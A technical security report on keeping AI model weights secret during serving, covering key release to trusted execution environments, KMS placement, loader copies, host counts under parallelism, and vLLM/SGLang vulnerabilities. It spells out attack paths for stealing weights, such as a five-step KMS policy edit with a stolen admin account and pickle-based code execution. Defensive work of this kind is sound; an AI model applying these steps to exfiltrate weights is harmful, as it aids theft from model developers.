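Loading through encrypted staging buffers can be slow. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) report that vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds in confidential mode to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model of 59 GiB. The time was almost identical on two very different NVIDIA GPUs, which suggests that software was the bottleneck. The transfer alone would take less than six seconds at the 11 gigabytes per second they measured for a single encrypted channel. Their own loader, which sends data over eight channels that it opens in advance, took 8.4 seconds. Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference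 comes from the loader and does not measure how much the protection slows loading. Slow loading is a security problem because it gives operators a reason to keep spare copies of the weights nearby.

### Three places for the KMS

The easiest choice is the key management service of the cloud provider that runs the model. It can already verify the provider's attestation documents and usually protects its keys well. But the provider can technically use the key, and so can anyone allowed to edit the key's policy.

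A KMS on the model owner's own machine puts the policy outside the cloud account's control. The owner must then secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys, and write or choose software that checks attestation documents correctly. These checks are easy to get wrong. Miggo's *CVE-2025-64186* describes a flaw in Evervault's library for verifying attestation documents from AWS enclaves. The library skipped any expected measurement that was missing from the document, so a document without the critical measurements could pass.

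Even after moving the KMS, a customer must still trust the provider if the provider produces the attestation. On AWS, the company's hypervisor signs the attestation document, so an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could forge one that any KMS would accept. For whole virtual machines, AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that the measurements of the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, are always constant. A customer therefore cannot use them to tell whether that code has changed.

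The KMS can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively making this mandatory. It is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. A power failure would then destroy the key unless another TEE also had it. Keeping a plaintext backup of the weights for that case would remove most of the benefit.

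A developer can also do without a KMS. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the TEE creates a key pair and publishes an attestation of the public key. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model for that TEE, so there is no policy for anyone to edit. But the key pair belongs to one running TEE, so the developer has to repeat the process after every restart. This is fine for an occasional audit, but a service that starts new model servers all day would need to automate the developer's part, and the automated system would amount to a KMS.

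### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the theft of an AWS administrator's account to show the weakness of a cloud-native KMS. Suppose C and K are in S3, AWS's storage service, and the key's policy follows AWS's published sample. A particular role may decrypt with the key only if its request includes an attestation document with the right image hashes. An attacker who has tricked an administrator out of their login can proceed as follows:

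1. Search the storage buckets and find C and K.
2. Look up which KMS key wrapped the DEK.
3. Add a statement to that key's policy that allows the attacker's role to decrypt with no conditions.
4. Send K to the KMS and receive the DEK in plaintext.
5. Download C and decrypt it on another computer.

The attacker never touches the TEE, so flawless hardware would not have helped. In the graph of components, the path to the weights runs from the administrator through the KMS.

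Step 3 may be unnecessary. If a key's owner doesn't supply a policy, AWS creates a default one that gives the owner's account full access, including decryption. The attestation condition limits only the statement that contains it, so if the operator adds that statement and leaves the default one in place, an administrator can still decrypt without attestation. AWS suggests excluding decryption from the account's general permissions. With that change, the attacker has to edit the policy, and the edit will show up in the logs.

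An alarm on policy changes is useful if someone reacts to it quickly. After step 4, the attacker has the DEK, so restoring the old policy achieves nothing and the only remaining chance is to stop the download. If the storage and the KMS are in separate accounts with different administrators, and policy changes need a second person's approval, an attacker needs two accounts instead of one. A KMS outside the cloud account stops the attack at step 3, unless the stolen login also works there.

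### Copies made on the way

Loaders copy the weights to save time, and many of the copies remain after loading. vLLM's configuration reference lists more than a dozen load formats. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo also describes shared storage and direct transfers between machines.

| Loader or feature | Copy it makes | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM default | Pages of the weight files in the operating system's file cache; for network storage, the whole checkpoint if it fits in 90% of available memory | List cached files on the worker's machine |
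| vLLM "eager" | The entire file in CPU memory during loading | Watch the worker's memory use at startup |
| vLLM download directory | Complete files on the local disk, by default in the Hugging Face cache | Search disks for very large files |
| vLLM "npcache" | Another copy on disk, in a different format | The same search |
| Dynamo model cache | A shared volume that all workers can read | List every container that mounts the volume |
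| ModelStreamer | A buffer in CPU memory, plus the file cache | Check the loader settings and the file cache |
| Weight cache daemon | Weights in GPU memory that belong to a separate process | List GPU processes after stopping the server |
| vLLM sleep mode, level 1 | Weights moved from the GPU to CPU memory | Check the memory of "sleeping" processes |
| ModelExpress | Weights copied from one machine's GPU to another's | List the sources registered with its server |

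Some of these change which components are inside the weight boundary. NVIDIA suggests also mounting Dynamo's shared volume in the frontend if the frontend should reuse the tokenizer files, but this lets the frontend read the weights too. The operator can instead give the frontend only the tokenizer files, as with vLLM's renderer.

The weight cache daemon is a small program that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the model server crashes, so a new server process can use them at once. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that the daemon cut the weight loading time for a trillion-parameter model from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds in SGLang, another open-source serving program. vLLM has a similar option. With such a daemon, stopping the model server no longer removes the weights from the machine. vLLM (2025) describes sleep mode as a way to unload a model while its process stays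 alive, and an operator could easily believe that the weights are gone in this case too.

Direct transfer between accelerators has the most serious consequence for key release. In ModelExpress, as NVIDIA describes it, a new worker asks a server which machines already run the model and copies the weights from one of them over the network, or loads them from storage if there are none. A worker that copies the weights receives them in plaintext without requesting a key, so the KMS checks only the first worker. Unless the workers verify each other's attestation before a transfer, someone who can start an unapproved worker on that network may get the weights from an approved one. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a related mechanism that sends new weights directly from training machines to running model servers, which also connects the training cluster to the serving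 cluster.

If the loader decrypts the weights, as with tensorizer, the operating system's file cache holds only ciphertext, but if disk encryption handles decryption, the cache holds plaintext because disk encryption works below it. Inside a confidential virtual machine, cached plaintext is still in encrypted memory. A copy written to disk loses that protection unless the virtual machine also encrypts the disk with a key the host doesn't have.

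A list of loader settings will miss copies made by crash dumps, swap files, snapshots and backups. One can find these copies by loading a test model with an unusual byte pattern in its weights, then searching a test machine's memory and disks for that pattern. The search has to run inside the confidential virtual machine because its memory is unreadable from outside. Some loaders convert the weights to a smaller number format, which would destroy the pattern, so it should go into a matrix that the loader does not convert.

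### When the wrong program gets the key

A KMS that works correctly can still release the key to a program that shouldn't have it. During development, engineers often start an enclave in debug mode to watch it run. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains that the measurements of such an enclave are all zeros, so the KMS refuses it the key if the policy lists real hashes. An engineer tired of these refusals may enter zeros in the policy or remove the condition. The KMS would then give the key to any program in debug mode, since every debug enclave has the same measurements. Zeros in the policy, or a successful decryption by a debug enclave, are clear signs of this mistake.

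Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in its loader and deploys a new image. An attacker who controls a host can still start the old image, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attack works whenever the policy still accepts the old image, which is likely if the policy checks who signed the image instead of its hash.

AWS recommends a signature condition for enclaves because it remains valid when the image changes, but this means earlier images also pass. For whole virtual machines, AWS warns that images signed with the old certificate will keep passing until the operator replaces the certificate. Checking exact hashes is safer, but the policy must change with every release, and each change could introduce an error. The extra work seems justified for weights worth protecting this carefully. Operators can detect the use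 of old images by looking for keys released to images that are no longer on the deployment list.

Measurements describe a machine at startup, and AWS's *Attestable AMIs* notes that later changes show up only after a restart, and only if they persist. An intruder who takes over an attested virtual machine through a bug can therefore still request the key with valid measurements. A read-only image with no remote login reduces this risk, and so does a program that requests the key once and then gives up permission to request it again. A forged attestation, for example after a physical attack on the processor, would also pass the KMS's checks.

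### Building an image that others can check

If an attacker controls the system that builds the image, the program will be malicious even though its measurements are accurate. The operator will add its hash to the policy, and nothing in the KMS log would look wrong.

The best check is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always gives exactly the same image. Two people build the image on separate systems, and the operator adds its hash to the policy only if their hashes match. Every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image. The forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* describes a tool that reproducibly builds attestable AWS machine images.

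When a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either using binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or using a program that a third party has built and verified. Both give weaker assurance than a reproducible build, because analysis can miss a well-hidden change and the third party could be compromised too.

Matching hashes do not prove that the code is safe, because both builders may have downloaded the same corrupted compiler or library. NVIDIA also ships its closed drivers as binaries that nobody outside the company can rebuild. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which build tools for Intel's enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They recommend starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the program needs.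 Current practice is far from this, since a typical vLLM image contains many libraries.

### Stolen ciphertext and a KMS that stays offline

A thief who copies the encrypted weights can keep them and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. Changing the KMS policy later or re-encrypting the original with a new key has no effect on the stolen file. But destroying every copy of the old DEK and of the KEK that wraps it helps, because then only a break in the encryption would expose the weights. This is a good reason to use a new DEK for each model version and not to wrap too many of them with the same KEK. Unusually large reads from the storage bucket may be the only sign of such a theft.

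Quantum computers threaten the delivery of the key more than the encrypted file. They would break RSA, a public-key method, but experts expect ciphers such as AES with long keys to hold up much better. AWS's KMS can use only RSA to encrypt a DEK that it sends to a TEE. An attacker who had recorded that message and stolen the encrypted file could one day recover the DEK and then the weights. The message also travels inside an encrypted connection, which the attacker would have to break as well.

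For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a model server has to load the weights. An attacker with a stolen administrator account could then use it to decrypt the weights only while the KMS is connected. The operator can also check each key release against the planned server starts and investigate any that don't match.

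An offline KMS suits a service with a fixed number of machines and infrequent restarts. A service that adds machines whenever traffic rises would have to connect the KMS so often that it would hardly be offline. Weight cache daemons and direct transfers between GPUs reduce the need for the key, but they create more plaintext copies and let workers that the KMS has never checked load the weights.

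## Counting the machines that hold plaintext weights

The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so operators split them across several, and a busy service also runs many copies. An intruder could find plaintext weights on any machine that holds all or part of a copy. The number of these machines depends on how the operator splits the model and how much traffic the service handles.

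### What each kind of split puts on an accelerator

NVIDIA's *Parallelism in TensorRT LLM*, part of the manual for the company's own serving software, describes the common ways of dividing a model.

Tensor parallelism splits a weight matrix W across S accelerators. Each accelerator holds one slice Wᵢ, about 1/S of the matrix, and computes xWᵢ for the same tokens as the others. The accelerators then combine their results. Some matrices stay whole, and NVIDIA's software leaves one of the attention matrices unsliced in the open model DeepSeek-R1.

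Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a group of consecutive layers, and the output of one group becomes the input of the next. Operators still use it for large models. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running prefill on two or four pipeline stages, depending on the workload.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. In most layers of such a model, many small blocks called experts replace one large block, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have 256 experts per layer and use 8 for each token. The operator puts different experts on different accelerators without splitting any expert. According to vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment*, every accelerator gets all the attention weights unless the operator also turns on tensor parallelism.

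Data parallelism copies the weights so that each copy can serve different requests. When combined with expert parallelism, it copies only the attention weights. A vLLM setting of eight-way data parallelism can therefore mean either eight full copies of the model or eight copies of the attention weights and a single set of experts. A count based on that setting alone could be wrong by a factor of eight.

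The set of experts an accelerator holds can also change during serving. Some experts are used much more often than others, so vLLM has an optional load balancer that moves expert weights between accelerators. By default, it computes a new placement every 3,000 steps. It can also keep extra copies of heavily used experts. For DeepSeek-V3, one extra expert on each accelerator takes about 2.4 GB of memory per accelerator. An intruder who stayed on one accelerator and saved every expert that arrived would gradually collect more than that accelerator's share of the weights.

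### Why prefill and decode both need the whole model

Large services increasingly run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines, an arrangement called disaggregated serving. NVIDIA's *Disaggregated Serving* explains that this lets Dynamo users configure each pool for its own bottleneck, computing power for prefill and memory for decode, and keeps long prompts from delaying answers in progress.

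Prefill and decode workers use the same weight matrices for different work. To compute a token's keys and values at layer 40, a prefill worker needs the output of layer 39, so it has to run the token through every earlier layer. It then passes the KV cache to a decode worker. The cache covers only the prompt, so the decode worker still has to run each new token through every layer, including the matrices that produce its query, key and value.

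In principle, a prefill worker could omit the block after the last attention step and the matrix that turns the final result into token probabilities. These are a small part of the weights, and current systems include them anyway. llm-d's *Disaggregated Serving*, which documents an open-source system for serving models on many machines, describes a prefill server that generates one token before handing the request to a decode server, so it needs these weights too.

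A decode worker in llm-d can also do prefill. llm-d skips the prefill pool if the decode worker already has most of the prompt in its cache, and falls back to the decode worker alone if the prefill server returns an error. Both cases require the decode pool to hold the whole model.

### The counts

Suppose a service has P prefill replicas and D decode replicas, each split over S accelerators, with g accelerators in each host. If the split leaves no accelerator without weights, then:

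accelerators that hold weights = (P + D) × S

full copies = P + D

hosts that suffice for one copy = ⌈S / g⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The vLLM documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 GB. Split across 16 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, the weights take up about 50 GB per GPU. With eight GPUs per host, one copy occupies two hosts.

If such a service ran 4 prefill and 8 decode replicas, it would hold 12 full copies of the weights on 192 GPUs across 24 hosts. A thief would need to break into two hosts, one with each half of the model. The two could belong to different replicas, as long as all replicas split the model in the same way. Any of the 12 hosts with one half could be paired with any of the 12 with the other, which makes 144 usable pairs. Adding replicas gives the thief more targets but doesn't increase the number of hosts needed.

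The prefill and decode pools often split the model differently. NVIDIA suggests more tensor parallelism for decode than for prefill, and according to the operations guide in llm-d's *Disaggregated Serving*, the reverse crashes the decode server for most model types. With S_P accelerators per prefill replica and S_D per decode replica, the total becomes P × S_P + D × S_D, and a thief would target the pool that splits the model across fewer accelerators. The example in llm-d's *P/D Disaggregation* has four prefill replicas with no split, so each prefill GPU holds the entire model.

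Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's detailed March 2025 account of its own inference system. A prefill unit spans 4 hosts with 8 GPUs each. Each layer has 256 regular experts and 32 redundant ones, so each GPU holds 9 of them per layer, plus one expert that every token uses and the attention weights. A decode unit has 144 GPUs on 18 hosts, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) also reports. Together, one prefill unit and one decode unit have 176 GPUs and hold two full copies of the weights.

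The redundant experts slightly change the number of hosts a thief needs. Three prefill hosts have room for only 216 of the 256 experts per layer, so the thief still needs all four. In a decode unit, where each GPU holds two experts, 16 hosts have room for exactly 256, so 16 of the 18 would be enough if the other two held only duplicates.

DeepSeek's service used 278 hosts, or 2,224 GPUs, at its peak and averaged 226.75 hosts. If every host at the peak belonged to a complete unit, the service had between 17 and 66 full copies of the weights, depending on the mix of units. Some were copies of V3 and others of R1. DeepSeek moves hosts to research and training when traffic is low at night. A host that held the weights in the afternoon may run an experiment a few hours later, so the operator has to clear its memory and disks in between.

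| Deployment | Accelerators per copy | Hosts that suffice for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's 405-billion-parameter example, 80 GB GPUs | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek prefill unit, 2025 | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek decode unit, 2025 | 144 | 16 to 18 |
| Ling-2.6-1T on H20 GPUs, 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B200 GPUs | 8 | 1 |
| llm-d's prefill example | 1 | 1 |

The single-host deployments include large models. LMSYS measured about 120 GB on each of eight GPUs for Ling-2.6-1T, which has a trillion weights. In its *ModelExpress* announcement, NVIDIA reports tests with the 806 GiB DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a single host with eight B200s. Storing weights in fewer bits, like using GPUs with more memory, lets a model fit on fewer hosts. At one byte per weight instead of two, vLLM's example would shrink to 405 GB and fit on one host of eight H100s.

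### Whether splitting the model protects it

Splitting the weights across workers keeps someone who removes one GPU from a rack, or who can read only one worker's memory, from getting all of them. The split does not help when the whole replica sits in one host, because a single kernel controls all its workers.

With several hosts, the defence depends on the break-ins being independent. If an intruder had an independent 1% chance of getting into each of the four hosts in a DeepSeek prefill unit, the chance of getting into all four would be one in a hundred million. But the hosts normally run the same software image with the same configuration under the same administrators, so a flaw or password that opens one will nearly always open the rest. The real chance of getting into all four is therefore probably much closer to 1%.

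An intruder often needs only one host to get the full weights, because splitting them across GPUs doesn't limit what each worker can read from storage. NVIDIA notes that in tensor-parallel deployments without a coordinated loader, every worker downloads the full checkpoint but keeps only its own slice in GPU memory. The rest may remain in the file cache or on the local disk.

Even a loader that fetches only its own slice of the weights typically uses credentials that cover the whole model. In NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* documentation for Dynamo, each worker uses its own storage credentials to stream weights from a bucket. An intruder who takes over one worker can use that worker's credentials to download the other slices.

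Running workers can also supply the weights, as in ModelExpress. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) presents R-Fork, a similar system for SGLang servers. It uses RDMA, a networking technique that lets one machine read another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. In one of R-Fork's two modes, a new server sends an HTTP request to a running one, receives the keys to the memory regions that contain the weights, and reads the weights directly. The running server's GPU does no extra work, so monitoring its activity wouldn't reveal the transfer, though a record of network traffic would.

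These services check that the two sides are compatible, but that doesn't establish that the new server has permission. R-Fork's planner checks that both sides have the same model, split the same way. ModelExpress compares an identifier computed from the model and its settings, and the weight cache daemon compares a list of similar details. An intruder who knows the configuration can supply the expected values.

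In vLLM, a single HTTP request can resize a running mixture-of-experts deployment. Alroy, Wu and colleagues explain in *Elastic Expert Parallelism in vLLM* (2026) that new workers start with placeholder weights. They receive the attention and embedding weights from GPUs already in service, and the load balancer then sends them their share of experts. An operator adds capacity by joining another machine to the Ray cluster, so anyone who can do that can get weights onto the machine the next time the deployment grows.

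Operators will be reluctant to give up these transfers between GPU hosts because they are much faster than downloads from cloud storage. Runway's *60x Faster Cold Starts*, which describes a system that an AI developer built for its own use, reports speeds of 2 to 10 gigabits per second per worker from cloud storage, compared with 200 to 400 between GPU hosts.

Research on training and serving models among strangers has tested a stricter form of the same defence. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider a model whose pipeline stages run on volunteers' machines, so that no participant ever has all of it. An attacker can still leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every stage. If the attacker controls a fraction p of the machines, and there are S stages with R replicas each, the chance of success within n rounds is roughly

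(pRn)^S

With p = 0.1%, R = 10 and S = 4, the probability is about 0.16% after 20 rounds, and doubling the number of rounds makes it 16 times as high.

Their remedy is to keep changing the weights. At each boundary between stages, the machines multiply the last matrix of one stage by a random invertible matrix M and the first matrix of the next stage by M⁻¹. These cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but a stage copied now will not fit one copied an hour later. The chance of collecting a matching set falls to about (n − 2)(3pR)^S, or 0.0015% in the same example. In tests on two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on quality. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time. Long and colleagues also used fine-tuning to repair a model assembled from mismatched layers, which took at least 60% of the computing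 power needed to train it from scratch.

This is an elegant defence against slow collection, but it seems a poor fit for a data centre. If one flaw gives access to every host, an intruder can copy all the stages between two changes, and the copies will match. An attacker can also calculate the missing matrix if the same input passes through the model before and after a change. Long and colleagues consider that impractical and easy to prevent in their setting, but in a commercial service the intruder could also be a customer and send the same prompt twice. The experiments were simulations on a single machine, so the overhead in a real deployment is uncertain.

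A split would count as a barrier only if each host had its own encrypted file containing only its slice, its own key, and credentials that open nothing else. Formats such as CryptoTensors, with a key for every matrix, would make this possible. The operator could no longer move experts freely between hosts to balance load, and a replacement for a failed host would need that host's key. Even then, the one-in-a-hundred-million calculation would be of little use unless the hosts had different flaws and different administrators.

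### What the other parts of a disaggregated system need

Separate pools need additional components to choose workers, move caches and distribute weights. Most of these components can work without the weights, though settings can change that.

| Component | What it needs to hold | Class, and what would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill worker | Its share of the model, prompts, and the KV cache until a decode worker collects it | Weight holder |
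| Decode worker | Its share of the model, the KV cache, answers | Weight holder |
| Dynamo frontend | Token definitions and the chat template | Token-only, unless it mounts the model volume |
| Dynamo's prefill router, llm-d's endpoint picker | Request data, load figures, what each worker has cached | Token-only |
| llm-d's routing sidecar | Requests and the addresses of prefill workers | Token-only at best, since it runs beside the decode server |
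| Discovery service | Workers' addresses and settings | Holds no weights, but whoever can write to it can attract requests |
| KV cache store | Keys and values from users' conversations | Token-only, unless its account can read checkpoints |
| ModelExpress server | A list of workers that have the weights, and how to reach them | Weight-capable, or a weight holder if it also distributes files |

NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* shows that Dynamo's router passes on only transfer details, such as cache block numbers and addresses, while the KV cache itself goes directly from one GPU to the other. The NIXL library, which runs inside the workers, copies the cache. llm-d also uses NIXL, and each of its decode instances eventually connects to every prefill instance, so the 4 prefill and 8 decode replicas in the earlier example would have 32 connections. A compromised decode worker could use its connections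 to read other users' cached prompts from the whole prefill pool.

Over each connection, a remote machine can read only the memory that the worker has registered with its network card. If the worker registers only the KV cache, the remote machine cannot read the weights. ModelExpress also uses NIXL, but it registers the weights. On a worker that registers both, a remote machine needs only the right keys and addresses to read the weights.

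NVIDIA states that the control part of ModelExpress never handles weight data. However, it exchanges the information a worker needs to read a peer's memory, so an intruder there who can also reach the GPU network may be able to read the weights. The Dynamo documentation describes a setting for clusters without shared storage in which the server streams the model files to the workers, and so holds the weights itself.

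llm-d places its sidecar, a small helper program, in the same pod as the decode server. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes, the most common container orchestrator, runs together on one machine. Containers in a pod share a network address, so a firewall around the pod doesn't separate the sidecar from the server's internal ports. Moving the sidecar to its own pod would allow a firewall between them.

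Cache stores contain sensitive user data but don't need the weights. DeepSeek keeps a cache on disk, and Analytics Vidhya reports that 56.3% of input tokens were already in it. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the company's file system, 3FS, handles cache lookups and also saves and loads checkpoints. Sharing the file system is efficient, but it means that only file system permissions prevent a cache client from reading the weights.

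### Links between serving hosts

vLLM warns that all communication between the hosts of a deployment is insecure by default. This includes the traffic of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism as well as KV cache transfers. Much of it relies on PyTorch, the software library underneath, whose distributed features send messages unencrypted, have no authorisation and accept connections from anywhere. One of its services, TCPStore, by default listens on every network interface of the machine, sometimes even when vLLM runs on a single host.

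vLLM's developers therefore advise operators to put the hosts on a dedicated, isolated network. The firewall should block all incoming connections except to the API server's port, and only trusted hosts should be able to reach the internal ports. This keeps outsiders away, but an intruder on one of the hosts is already inside. Weights also cross these links whenever a new worker copies them or the load balancer moves experts, so someone who can observe the traffic may not need to enter a host at all.

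Setting up fast networking can weaken the isolation further. When hosts lose contact over InfiniBand, a network technology common in GPU clusters, vLLM's troubleshooting advice is to check that every pod uses the host's network and runs in privileged mode. A privileged container is barely isolated from its host, and Kubernetes' rules for traffic between pods generally don't apply to those on the host's network.

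OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw that exposed operators even when they followed the advice. It affected vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only deployments that transferred KV caches with the PyNcclPipe component on the older V0 engine. Operators could specify a private address for the transfers, but TCPStore listened on all interfaces. An attacker who could reach the port could run code on the machine, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Version 0.8.5 restricts the service to the private address. Operators could have found the problem by checking which ports a running server had open, but not by reading the configuration.

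A second flaw shows that splitting a model across hosts may do little to protect it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) concerns tensor parallelism across several hosts, again only with the V0 engine, in versions from 0.5.2 up to but not including 0.10.0. The secondary hosts decoded messages from the primary host with pickle, a Python format that can make the receiving program run code. Someone who had compromised the primary host could therefore take over all the others and collect every slice of the model. An attacker on the local network who could redirect the traffic could do the same without compromising the primary host.

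The flaw became public in May 2025 as OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025). vLLM's developers decided not to fix it, because the V0 engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the fix would have been invasive. They recommended using a secure network instead. The newer V1 engine isn't affected, so operators on old versions have reason to upgrade. Other projects decode messages in a similar way. In July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a comparable flaw in SGLang's backup system for expert parallelism. No patch was available at the time.

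## Separating input parsing from the processes that hold weights

Flaws in the links between hosts are mostly useful to an intruder who has already reached the internal network. But any user can send input to the code that reads requests, and can choose every byte of the prompt, image or video. A serious enough bug in that code lets a user run their own program wherever the code runs, so the code should be isolated from the weights as much as possible.

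### The code that reads a request

Every text request passes through web handling, a chat template and a tokenizer. A request with media also needs code that downloads files and decodes images, sound or video. Many servers also let the user send an output grammar, which is a formal description of the required answer format, such as a JSON schema. Some also accept precomputed embeddings, the arrays of numbers that the model would otherwise compute from text or an image.

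| Code | vLLM | SGLang | Dynamo with vLLM workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP, JSON, chat template, tokenizer | API server | Main server process | Frontend |
| Downloading from a link | API server | Main server process, or a separate encoder server | Worker, by default |
| Image decoding | API server | The same | Worker, by default |
| Video decoding | API server | The same | Worker, even if a separate encode worker exists |
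| Output grammar | Engine core | Scheduler process, which also runs the model | Worker |
| Precomputed embeddings, if enabled | API server | Main server process | Worker |

A Dynamo worker is a complete vLLM engine that holds the model weights. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* explains that Dynamo's default frontend only identifies each image and works out how many tokens it will occupy. The worker then downloads and decodes the original file, so the decoders run in the same worker as the weights. An alternative frontend does all the media processing itself and sends the worker the resulting arrays.

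The bugs in this code are mostly ordinary. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 295 security advisories for packages related to language models, found no weakness specific to such models. Code injection was the most frequent type with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe decoding of data with 22 each. One advisory describes a flaw in the package spacy-llm that let attackers run code through a template, which is a small program.

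Downloading files for users is risky even if every decoder is free of bugs. In an attack called server-side request forgery, a user supplies a link to an internal service. The vLLM project warns that such links can reach a cloud provider's metadata service, which on many clouds gives account credentials to the machine that requests them. If that account can read the weight storage, an attacker who sees the response could use the credentials to read the weights without running any code on the server. Seeing the response is difficult, however, because the server expects an image.

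vLLM has had to repair its link handling twice. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a request forgery flaw in versions from 0.5.0 up to but not including 0.11.0, which the developers answered with a list of permitted domains. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) describes a way around the restriction on hosts. vLLM parsed each link with two different libraries, and they disagreed about where some links led.

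### CVE-2026-22778

In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let a stranger run commands on a server by sending it a link to a video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces their advisory, which describes two bugs that an attacker could combine.

The first bug made vLLM return an address from the server's memory when it received an invalid image. The address was in an error message from PIL, a Python image library. Operating systems load programs at random addresses to hide their location from attackers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

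The second bug was a heap overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that video files can use for frames. vLLM reached this decoder through the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. The overflow has a separate identifier, CVE-2025-9951, so an operator who follows only vLLM's advisories can miss flaws in the decoders that vLLM uses.

The combined flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 to just before 0.14.1 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Only servers with a video model are vulnerable. vLLM requires no API key by default, and setting one doesn't prevent the attack, which also works through a route that ignores the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so the remaining option is to upgrade. MITRE (2026), which maintains the official CVE records, listed no known exploitation on 3 February,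 one day after publication.

### Why a separate process is not enough

vLLM loads media in the API server, so the attacker's code would start there and not in the GPU workers that hold the weights. In the usual single-container deployment this makes little difference, because the API server can open the weight files too.

Hiding the weight files from the API server does not stop it from reaching the weights through shared environment variables and cache directories. Running the server under a separate user account can block both routes, but if it is in the same container as the workers, it still shares their network and can reach their internal ports.

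The operator can move the API server to its own container on another machine, with no model files or storage credentials. An attacker who controls the server can still use its connection to send messages to the engine. Whether the weights are safe then depends on how the engine handles a malicious message.

### ShadowMQ

Several engines would have run code from such a message. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that inference projects had copied one another's unsafe code for decoding internal messages, a finding it called ShadowMQ. The projects passed messages between processes with the ZeroMQ library and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can make the receiver run code. The receiving sockets did not check who was sending.

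Oligo first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. The scan detected ZeroMQ in general, so it does not show how many of those servers an attacker could have taken over.

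The Hacker News lists the fixed versions, and Oligo gives the dates:

| Project | Response by November 2025 | Could a compromised front end still use pickle? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 | No |
| vLLM | Left the old V0 engine unfixed and made V1 the default | Only on V0 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Added an HMAC check in version 0.18.2 | Yes, if it has the key |
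| Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack in June 2025 | No |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Yes |
| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | None | Yes |

NVIDIA's fix uses an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects messages whose code is wrong, which stops attackers on the network who don't have the key. It doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the front end, because the front end needs the key to send ordinary requests and can use it to sign malicious ones too. If the receiver still decodes pickle after the check, the HMAC does not separate the parser from the weights.

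In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more pickle flaws in SGLang, one of them in the system that lets it run its image encoder on separate servers. Orca Security, whose researcher reported them, places that flaw in the component that receives the encoder's output. An operator who had moved image handling away from the language model would therefore have opened a new way into the language model's server. Version 0.5.10 fixes both flaws.

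In May, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). One flaw was again the unpickling of data received over a socket, this time in the scheduler for image and video generation, which listened on every network interface by default. Another affected servers that enabled an option to let requests include Python objects. When CERT/CC published, the maintainers had not responded to it and no patch existed.

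### Remedies, from cheap to expensive

The measure with the least overhead is to switch off inputs that nobody needs, which removes features but adds no time per request. A vLLM server without a video model was never vulnerable to CVE-2026-22778. Dynamo's vLLM workers reject all media unless the operator sets a flag at startup, and vLLM has a similar flag for precomputed embeddings. For SGLang, NVIDIA ships a container image with no software video decoder. The GPU hardware decodes the common formats H.264 and H.265, and users cannot send video in any other format.

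Links also need restrictions. An operator can accept only files included in the request, or permit a short list of domains and refuse redirects, which could otherwise lead from a permitted domain to a forbidden one. Dynamo's SGLang backend refuses links to private addresses by default. vLLM limits the size of inputs because a sparse embedding of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. Size limits prevent out-of-memory crashes, but a small file can still trigger a decoder bug.

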